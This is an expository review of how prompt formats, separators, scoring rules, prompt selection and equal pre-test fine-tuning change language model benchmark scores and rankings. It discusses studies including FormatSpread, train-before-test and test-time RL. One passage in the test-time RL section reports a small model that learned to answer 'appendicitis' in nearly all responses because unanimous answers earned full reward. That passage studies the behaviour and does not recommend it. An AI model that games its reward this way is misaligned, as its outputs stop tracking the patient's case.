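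With eight solved examples in the prompt, using commas as separators raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the gain didn't depend on commas looking familiar. Adding tokens without changing the grouping didn't help.

The errors also point to alignment. When the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 94% of sums right if the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, but only 8.25% if it was longer than both. In nearly all of those failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made little difference.

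When the examples showed GPT-3.5 how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had them. Singh and Strouse repeated the tests on later versions from June 2023 and found that the effect was smaller in larger models but still present.

### Representations that solve part of the task

A helpful representation may raise the score by doing part of the task for the model. This objection is serious for ARC, which Chollet designed partly to test object recognition. An object list adds no information to the grid, but it can still save the model a difficult step. Xu and colleagues accept this and credit their results to ARGA and GPT-4 together.

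One check is whether somebody could write the conversion without knowing the rule. The converter should treat every puzzle in the same way, and it should not use the answer to choose what to show. Another check is whether a simple program without a language model also benefits. Write $S(M, r)$ for the score of model $M$ with representation $r$, and $S(P, r)$ for the score of the program. Changing from $r$ to $r'$ gives the gains

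$$G_M = S(M, r') - S(M, r), \qquad G_P = S(P, r') - S(P, r).$$

If only the model gains from the new form, the old form probably added a difficulty that was not part of the task. If the program gains too, the new form probably made the task itself easier. The program must not already convert the old form into the new one, because $G_P$ would then be zero even if the new form made the task easier. A suitable program for ARC would search through simple operations, first on cells and then on objects, with the same time limit for each.

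Adding commas to the numbers passes both checks, because it can be done without knowing the sum and doesn't help an ordinary adding program. GPT-3.5 can also add the commas itself, which is further evidence that the higher score reflects what the model can do. Similarly, GPT-4o wrote its own descriptions in Wang and colleagues' tests on Mini-ARC, so its gain there did not come from another system.

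Xu and colleagues' object lists are more open to the objection that the input supplies part of the solution. ARGA has several ways to group cells into objects, and for each puzzle Xu and colleagues used the one that ARGA rated best for producing the solution, which reveals something about the rule. They also picked the 50 puzzles because ARGA had already solved them by searching with only 15 functions, so a simple program could solve more of them with these objects than GPT-4 could. If the 50 puzzles are among the 400 training puzzles, the net gain on the other 350 was only 6. The objection applies less to the rotation test, because GPT-4's sharp drop on vertical puzzles occurred with plain text, before ARGA supplied any objects.

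Banwait's work shows that one description can mix two kinds of help, geometric facts and guesses about what each object does. Code can compute which areas connect and which shapes match, and these facts were always right on 23 games held out from development. The guesses were right only 6% to 50% of the time. In a separate trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed with screenshots alone, then finished in 6 actions after Banwait told it the objects' roles and how a level worked. Banwait takes this as evidence that the model's planning was already sound, but the briefing fails the first check because most of a player's task in ARC-AGI-3 is discovering how the level works.

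A program with no neural network can provide a useful baseline for the second check. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that searches for short programs using built-in pattern matchers and scores 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles. Those pattern matchers already find some of the structure, so an evaluator would have to switch off any that duplicate the new representation before measuring $G_P$.

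## One question under many prompt formats and scoring rules

Commas helped GPT-3.5 add because they changed how the tokenizer grouped the digits. Punctuation can also change a score for no known reason. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the separators, spacing, capital letters and list numbering style in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the instructions, solved examples and test items fixed.

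In one task, the model reads a short passage and says whether it involves a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. These two templates differ only in their colons:

```
passage:<text>
 answer:<text>
```

```
passage <text>
 answer <text>
```

Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Guessing would score about 25%, so the colons biased the model toward wrong labels rather than just making its answers random.

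### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst formats

Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar that generates formats. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator and a slot for text, and the grammar also sets what goes between fields. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, ignoring capital letters. For equivalent formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the spread is

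$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{accuracy}(p_i) - \min_i \text{accuracy}(p_i).$$

Running hundreds of formats on every test item takes a lot of computation, so the search program FormatSpread tests each format on only some of the items. It spends half its budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst. To find the best, it keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In each round it draws one plausible accuracy per format, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats get more tests, and poor ones soon get none. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method came within 1 point of the true spread between the best and worst formats, while dividing the evaluations equally among formats came within 4.

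Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points across ten random formats per task, and they report a spread as large as 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. When they searched 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) did not eliminate the spread. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are not estimates for current models.

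Even when every model gets the same prompt format, the comparison can still depend on which format is used. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time.

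### How much of the spread comes from marking

Sclar and colleagues mostly marked answers by checking which valid option the model gave the highest probability. When they instead checked whether the model's written output began with the right answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. The ranking of the two templates on the stereotype task also reversed, with the one with colons scoring 61.2% and the one without scoring 33.2%. The output often contained no valid option, so part of the apparent change in accuracy was a change in how often the model gave a usable answer.

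Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that marking causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They then replaced the usual marking with a language model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and used to check whether the response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions (not the ARC grid puzzles), Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual marking. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5 when the language model did the marking.

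Rankings became more stable as well. These are average correlations between the model rankings that different templates produce, where 1 means that every template ranks the models the same way:

| Benchmark | Models | Usual marking | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

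Three students marked 3,600 of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Two older models, including LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, also became much more stable when the judge scored their answers, so the result isn't only due to newer models being less sensitive to prompt format.

Hua and colleagues blame rigid answer matching, but that describes only part of their experiment. On the multiple-choice benchmarks (the top three rows), the usual marking compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge read text that the model had written, so the switch changed both how the model answered and how strictly the evaluator marked it. NarrativeQA is a better test of matching, because its usual marking counts shared words and gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH, the usual marking already recognised equivalent expressions,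 and the judge made no difference. So poor matching exaggerates sensitivity, and comparing option probabilities is a fragile way to mark multiple-choice questions. Parupudi's tests of 12 models suggest the same.

The students' marks also show some sensitivity that marking can't explain. Only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and 52% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change, if the gains and losses cancel out.

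### Prompts that never state the task

Some prompts in sensitivity studies don't tell the model what to do. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten such minimal prompts with ten that state the task and list the permitted answers. A minimal prompt for classifying a film review gives the review followed by "All in all, the film was". An instruction prompt asks for the sentiment and gives "negative" and "positive" as the possible answers. The study tested three LLaMA models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

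When Pecher and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two labels, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B classified 69.2% of reviews correctly with minimal prompts and 85.4% with instructions. The standard deviation across prompts fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 57.0%, and the standard deviation fell from 14.4 to 0.6 points.

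When they instead searched the model's written output for a label, the minimal prompts scored 4.1% on the reviews and the instruction prompts 72.7%. With a minimal prompt, the model often kept writing about the film. The words "negative" and "positive" had a combined probability of only about 2.5%, so the comparison was between two unlikely outputs. It can still be informative, since LLaMA-3.2-3B got 82.6% of reviews right even though the two labels had a combined probability of only 0.8%.

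Instructions didn't always help, and they often lowered accuracy on sorting news stories by topic. Two solved examples per class helped more reliably. Added to minimal prompts, they raised the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1's score on MMLU from 51.2% to 66.7% and cut the standard deviation from 20.7 points to 2.4. But missing instructions can't explain the earlier results on separators and spacing, because the prompts in Sclar's paper contained both an instruction and solved examples. Pecher and colleagues nevertheless list that paper among those with underspecified prompts.

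Pecher and colleagues also trained linear probes on each layer's hidden states. In the middle layers, average probe accuracy was only slightly higher for instruction prompts than for minimal ones, even where output accuracy differed by 16 points. The exception was MMLU with LLaMA-3.1, where instructions had a clear advantage. They conclude that omitting the instruction mainly harms processing in the final layers. The probe results are good evidence that the two kinds of prompt leave similar information in the middle layers. They are weaker evidence about variation from one wording to the next, because the paper reports the probes' averages over prompts and not the spread. The study also had no random-weight control.

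Probe accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell to roughly chance in the final layers. The paper interprets this drop as the models starting to fail, but the final hidden state still contained information that the linear probe did not recover. Checking whether "positive" is more probable than "negative" is itself a linear classification of that state, and it was right 69% to 85% of the time.

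### Asking about a sentence or reading its probability

A scoring rule can add a task of its own. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, an evaluator can compare

$$P(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{is} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}).$$

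The evaluator can instead present the same words with the question "What word is most likely to come next?" and compare the two verbs as answers. The model may then answer wrongly because it also has to interpret the question.

Hu and Levy compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with three ways of prompting it for an answer, using six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The tasks were predicting a sentence's last word, choosing the more plausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and picking the better of two sentences. Direct measurement nearly always scored at least as well as prompting. Models that scored above chance when prompted did better when shown both sentences than when shown only one. The further a task and its wording were from ordinary next-word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed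 with its probabilities.

Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't prove that it lacks the grammatical knowledge. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they quote, objects to separating a language model's knowledge from its performance in this way. People make slips of grammar that they can correct with more time, but a language model's output follows directly from its weights and the prompt, so Katzir holds that its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that the weights produce one distribution for the bare sentence and another for the question, and that the knowledge may show up only in the first. Probabilities are better evidence of what a model has learned about English, but the question is a better test of a writing assistant that has to tell people whether their sentences are correct.

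This advice is compatible with the finding that comparing option probabilities is fragile, because the two methods measure different things. Hu and Levy's direct method measures the probability of the sentence itself, without asking the model a question. The usual scoring of multiple-choice tests measures the probability of a label such as "B" after a question, so the model still has to interpret the question and the labels. The direct method requires access to probabilities, which developers may withdraw. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the ability to get the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

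### Whether harder formats penalise small models more

Auxiliary task demands, such as understanding the question, hinder younger children more than older ones. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same pattern in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

They used two pairs of methods. On number-pattern analogies and on trick problems, the model either wrote the answer or had its probabilities compared across a fixed set of answers. On word prediction and grammar, they either asked the model or read the probabilities directly. Except for word prediction, they measured the gap in log odds:

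$$G = \log\frac{a_{\text{easy}}}{1 - a_{\text{easy}}} - \log\frac{a_{\text{hard}}}{1 - a_{\text{hard}}},$$

where $a_{\text{easy}}$ and $a_{\text{hard}}$ are the accuracies with the less and the more demanding method. A model that scores 80% and 50% has a gap of 1.39, and one that scores 95% and 88% has a gap of 0.95. For word prediction, they used the difference in the log probability of the correct word.

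The gap tended to shrink as models grew. The evidence for this trend was strong for word prediction ($p = 0.005$) and analogies ($p = 0.009$), borderline for grammar ($p = 0.046$) and not significant for the trick problems. The Pythia models mostly showed no such trend. Hu and Frank also followed OLMo 7B through training. On both analogies and word prediction, the model showed its ability earlier under the less demanding methods.

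Guessing complicates the comparison between choosing an answer and writing one. A model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right option but will almost never write the right answer, so there is a large gap between its two scores even though it has no hidden ability. For example, in one of the trick problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. The easier method counted a model as right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the intuitive one. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability, but they gave strange answers a much higher probability than either, so the method gave them credit for problems they couldn't solve.

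The word prediction and grammar tests give better evidence, because guessing doesn't favour either method. They support the claim that asking a question lowers small models' scores more than large models' scores, at least for base models of that period.

Prompt format still affects the scores of newer models, but the evidence does not show that model size explains how much. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions from educational materials, reports that models scoring above 94% on multiple choice can fall below 25% on open completion and below 10% on finding errors in a text. The last two formats may also require more knowledge, since recognising a painter's name is easier than recalling it. In Pecher and colleagues' tests, the base version of LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.2% because it almost never wrote a usable label for a film review, even with instructions. The newer LLaMA-3.2-3B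 scored 64.3% with less than a quarter of the weights, so its training evidently mattered more than its size. It is an open question whether today's smaller models still lose more than the larger ones when the format changes.

### Fixed prompt, mean, best prompt or distribution

If accuracy depends on the prompt, an evaluator has to decide what to report. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with up to hundreds of paraphrases per task. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the prompt lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. In 15 of 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders.

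In a made-up example, two models answer so many questions with each of five prompts that sampling error is negligible:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70% | 71% | 69% | 72% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Model D | 85% | 60% | 55% | 62% | 58% | 64% | 85% |

Model C beats Model D by 6 points when scores are averaged over the prompts, but D wins by 13 when each model is scored on its best prompt. A benchmark that used only prompt 1 would put D ahead by 15 points, while any other single prompt would put C ahead by at least 10.

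Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing the summary by its use. A company that will put every request into one template should compare the models' best prompts, and should buy Model D. If users write their own prompts, the mean is more relevant and Model C is safer. For a product that needs both, they propose a combined score,

$$\text{CPS} = \text{best} \times \big(1 - (\text{best} - \text{mean})\big),$$

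which gives 0.71 for C and 0.67 for D. The best prompt is also the natural summary for someone who wants to know what a model can do after some elicitation, although it may reveal little, as with the reworded time-series prompts. A single fixed prompt is enough when it is the one that people will actually use. For agents, the harness supplies much of the prompt, so comparing prompts there also means comparing software.

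This disagreement between summaries occurs in real data. On a task that asks for rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with 74% on their best prompts, but their means were 17% and 15%. Models built on LLaMA often scored below 5% on a large share of the paraphrases, so a low mean can reflect many near-total failures rather than consistently mediocre performance.

The mean also depends on the evaluator's choice of prompts. If the evaluator added ten more prompts that worked like prompt 1, Model D's mean would rise to 78% and Model C's would stay at 70%, reversing their ranking. Reporting the whole distribution would at least show readers that D scores 62% or less with four of the five prompts and 85% with the other. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents a method called PromptEval, which estimates the distribution over hundreds of prompts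 using only as many model runs as it takes to test two to four prompts in full. The paper leaves open how to choose the set of prompts.

### Choosing the prompt on the test items

The best prompt needs one more precaution. Let $A_p$ be a model's true accuracy with prompt $p$ and $\hat{A}_p$ its accuracy on a particular set of test items. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_p \hat{A}_p\big] \;\ge\; \max_p A_p,$$

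because the prompt with the highest measured score is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% with each of 20 prompts, and the evaluator tests every prompt on 100 items. Each measured score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 79%. Another model with a true accuracy of 75%, tested with one prompt, would usually score lower. With 1,000 items, the best score would still average nearly 73%. In practice, a model tends to miss many of the same items under different prompts, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

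To remedy this, Mizrahi and colleagues advise choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another. In the example, the chosen prompt's score would fall back to about 70% on the new items. For a fair comparison, every model should also get the same number of candidate prompts and the same number of items for choosing among them.

Mizrahi and colleagues scored the best prompt on the same items they used to find it, generally 100 per prompt. Luck may have added a few points to the 74% on rhymes, but it can't explain a lead of more than 50 points over the mean. Chance could account for a larger share of the smaller spreads that Sclar and colleagues found. A spread is the highest format's score minus the lowest's, and chance tends to raise the highest and lower the lowest. With 1,000 items, accuracy near 50% and independent errors, ten equally good formats would still show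 a spread of about 5 points. Sclar and colleagues used the same items for every format, so chance probably contributed less than that, but it could account for part of their median spread of 7.5 points.

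## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Solved examples in a prompt give a model a little practice at a task, but many models have had far more practice before an evaluator prompts them. Suppose two models are equally good, but one developer also trained its model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from various exams. That model will probably score higher on MMLU, even if neither model was trained on any MMLU questions.

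In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean practising the type of question a test contains. It differs from contamination, where the test items themselves leak into the training data. Leaked items spoil a test, but practising a type of question is legitimate, and developers do it openly. Some put instruction data into pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of their pretraining data to look more like question answering, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data partly by checking which mixtures did best on benchmarks.

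Outsiders can't measure how much practice each model has had, because most developers keep their training data private. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore propose giving every model the same large amount of practice before testing it.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

They tested 56 base models from 2021 to mid-2024, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention these training practices. To compare older and newer models at equal training compute, they fitted

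$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $C$ is pretraining compute, about six operations per weight per training token. Scores stay at chance until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$ and then rise at rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The noise term is $\epsilon$.

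Before fine-tuning, newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model for MMLU on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K on about 600,000 maths problems. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and many that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than 10 points.

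They also checked that the method can remove an advantage that comes from practice alone. They fine-tuned copies of the older models and left the originals unchanged. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. After both groups received the full fine-tuning, the gap was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Rankings also changed, with models moving an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models beat the Llama 2 models at equal compute, and the Pythia models, whose training text probably contained little practice material, did no better than chance at any size. Afterward, all three families followed about the same trend.

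After fine-tuning, models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and the fitted curve explained 99% of the variation on MMLU. But the half-point gap on GSM8K is an imprecise estimate. In a related regression, the remaining gap had a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 on MMLU, so newer models could still have a real advantage of about 6 points on GSM8K.

### The same questions in two formats

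If newer models had memorised leaked answers, they should lead however the evaluator asks the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with the science questions of ARC-Challenge and with HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Evaluators usually score both by comparing how probable the model finds the text of each possible answer, without listing the options. MMLU's standard format lists the options and asks for a letter. These are the sizes of the gap between newer and older models, in points:

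| Benchmark | Answer text compared | Options listed | Options listed, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there is little sign that they knew more. The evidence that their advantage came from familiarity with the test format is therefore much stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K, where training on 600,000 maths problems may teach a model maths as well as the format. The GSM8K result shows that older models could catch up by training on maths problems, but it doesn't show that the newer models' skill was superficial.

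Results on GPQA, a set of science questions, and MuSR, a reasoning test, are also evidence against leaked answers as the explanation for newer models' higher scores. The organisers of a public leaderboard had chosen both tests partly because leaks were unlikely, since GPQA's creators restrict access to its questions and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both, and fine-tuning on other multiple-choice questions cut the gap to 0.2 points or less.

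The adjustment worked less well on two harder benchmarks. Fine-tuning removed only 19% of the newer models' lead on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, and the remaining lead was still statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice questions were a poor match, since most had four options and MMLU Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This result supports their explanation for MMLU Pro, but newer models may also be better at hard problems.

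### Sudden jumps in ability

Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow, with small models guessing and larger ones improving quickly beyond a certain size. This matters for forecasting, because tests on small models would give no warning of what larger ones could do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of multiple-choice questions and estimated where MMLU scores began to rise above chance. They also measured how well a straight line fitted accuracy against the logarithm of compute, where an $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit:

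| Practice questions | Compute at which scores start to rise (operations) | $R^2$ of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.95 |

After practice on 64,000 questions, scores began to rise at about a twentieth of the original compute. That is roughly the difference in compute between a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and one with 410 million. Scores on GSM8K followed a similar pattern.

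On MMLU, the jump in scores remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the model's probabilities. Other researchers had argued that emergence comes from measuring accuracy, since a model's probability for the right answer can rise smoothly long before that answer becomes its first choice. Progress was smoother, even when measured by accuracy, when the test compared the text of the answers without listing the options. So most of the jump on MMLU seems to have come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning moved the point where improvement starts to smaller models but didn't eliminate it, and the result doesn't rule out sudden jumps on other tasks.

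### Agreement among 24 benchmarks

If uneven practice distorts rankings, equal practice should make different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 base and instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion weights. They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation items.

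To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on half the model pairs. The average across benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised the average only to 0.61.

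Much of this agreement comes from larger models beating smaller ones. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, it was much lower:

| Billions of weights | Tested directly | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Fine-tuning helped in every group, but a $\tau$ of 0.28 means agreement on only about 64% of pairs. The team advertises its public leaderboard, LM-Harmony, as giving rankings that are much more likely to carry over to a user's own data, but the improvement is modest for someone choosing among models with 7 to 8 billion weights. People choosing a model often have a size in mind already, since size largely determines what hardware they need.

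Fine-tuning could also create agreement by erasing real differences between models. Zhang and colleagues' best evidence against this comes from before any fine-tuning, when they measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. Among base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. The models' order after fine-tuning therefore reflects differences that already existed, though size probably explains much of this correlation too. Among instruction-tuned models, $\tau$ was only 0.51.

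The choice of benchmarks may have favoured the method slightly. Zhang and colleagues excluded five benchmarks because more than 20% of models, mostly very small ones, did not improve after fine-tuning.

### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of substitute training data can change the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

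Their alternative, published in March 2026, needs only one labelled example and the benchmark's own questions without the answers. It has two stages:

1. The model repeatedly attempts the labelled example, writing 32 responses each time. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with the correct answer more likely, which teaches the model what kind of output the test expects.
2. The model writes 32 responses to each of a series of test questions. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that gave it. If 20 responses say 42 and the other 12 say various other things, the 20 get the reward, whether or not 42 is right.

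The second stage mainly trains the model to give its most common answer more consistently, without teaching it new facts. This helps when that answer is right but can reinforce an error when it is wrong. The first stage keeps the model from settling on one answer for nearly every question. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because unanimous answers earn the full reward even if they don't depend on the patient's case.

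Training on the test questions could cause overfitting. To check for this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 into two halves, trained models on one without its answers, and scored them on both. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen half, which is good evidence that the models had not just adapted to particular questions. However, the check covered only one benchmark and small models, and its second stage used a fifth of the learning rate of the main MATH500 experiments.

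With this method, the choice of labelled example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than a point. The method also raised the correlation between model rankings on two maths benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91.

Models that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning had published scores averaging 27 points above that of their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After Wang and Heckel applied their procedure, the gap almost disappeared. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. The procedure doesn't erase every difference, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, kept its lead.

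Part of the change may come from comparing scores measured under different conditions. The scores before alignment came from other teams' papers, and Wang and Heckel limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which could hold back a model that reasons at length. Their results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights show how this can matter:

| | MATH500, published | MATH500, after alignment | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after alignment |
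|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned for reasoning | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |

On MATH500, the base model's 40-point rise accounts for most of the change, and its initial score of 0.6% was clearly a poor measure of its ability. The fine-tuned model's score also fell on both benchmarks, but on the harder one, OlympiadBench, the fine-tuned model still solved about 30% more problems than the base model.

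The procedure is itself reinforcement learning on maths problems, so a base model that catches up has had a short version of the training being studied. Its success shows that one labelled example and some unlabelled questions can replace most of the original fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning adds an ability or reveals one the model already had.

The method is useful in practice for the clinical benchmark, which has no training set. Google's MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached about the same accuracy as doctors. These models received all the clinical information at once. Wang and Heckel did not test the version in which a model has to request examinations and test results. They also warn that majority voting is poorly suited to tasks such as programming, because agreement among programs is not a reliable sign that they work.

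### Present performance and the training budget

In a made-up example, Model E has already had plenty of practice at a task and Model F has had none:

| | Tested directly | After 1,000 examples | After 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| Model F | 45% | 60% | 68% |

The right column for ranking the models depends on how much data a company will use for fine-tuning. A company that will use the model as it comes should choose E, and so should one that can fine-tune on only 1,000 examples. One that can fine-tune on 100,000 examples should choose F.

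Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's present performance from what they call its potential. They recommend direct tests for deciding whether a model is ready to use, and testing after equal fine-tuning for choosing a model to develop further. This division is reasonable. A model's lead on direct tests can still be useful to people who will never fine-tune it, even if the lead disappears after fine-tuning.

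The budget is a more difficult problem. Let $S_i(x)$ be model $i$'s score after a total amount of practice $x$, $e_i$ the unknown amount its developer gave it, and $b$ the amount the evaluator adds. A direct test measures $S_i(e_i)$, and a test after equal fine-tuning measures $S_i(e_i + b)$. The developer's practice stops mattering only if

$$S_i(e_i + b) \approx S_i(b),$$

which requires extra practice to have almost no effect by the time a model has had $b$. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. Their evidence that they trained enough is that older models caught up with newer ones, which is also the result they want to explain. The experiment with fine-tuned copies is more convincing, because they knew which models had received extra practice and the gap still closed.

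Other results show that the amount of practice matters. In the emergence experiment, going from 16,000 to 64,000 practice questions still halved the compute at which scores began to rise. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, benchmarks agreed least when models got no examples, more when they got five examples in the prompt, and most when they were fine-tuned.

Models trained on the same data may still need different learning rates. The standard rate made several models from 2024 worse, including Llama 3 8B, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lowered it for those models. They then tested whether their settings favoured older models by giving each newer model the best of five learning rates and keeping the older models' rates the same. The older models had led by half a point on MMLU, and after this change the newer ones led by half a point. Learning rates therefore don't explain why the gap between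 older and newer models closed, though this test did not vary the amount of data.

An evaluator can keep a model closer to its original state by giving it very little practice. Selen Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes freezing the model and training only ten vectors placed in front of the input. Training lasts 80 steps, which takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion weights. The vectors act as a learned prompt, so the evaluator doesn't have to search for the best wording. So little training is less likely to teach the model a new skill, but it may also leave more of the differences in models' earlier practice in place.

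Full fine-tuning takes much more computing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 H100 GPU-hours to fine-tune their models and 400 to test them. For a small Qwen model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel estimated that an evaluation with fine-tuning on labelled data takes 32 times as long as a direct test, compared with 6.6 times for their own method.

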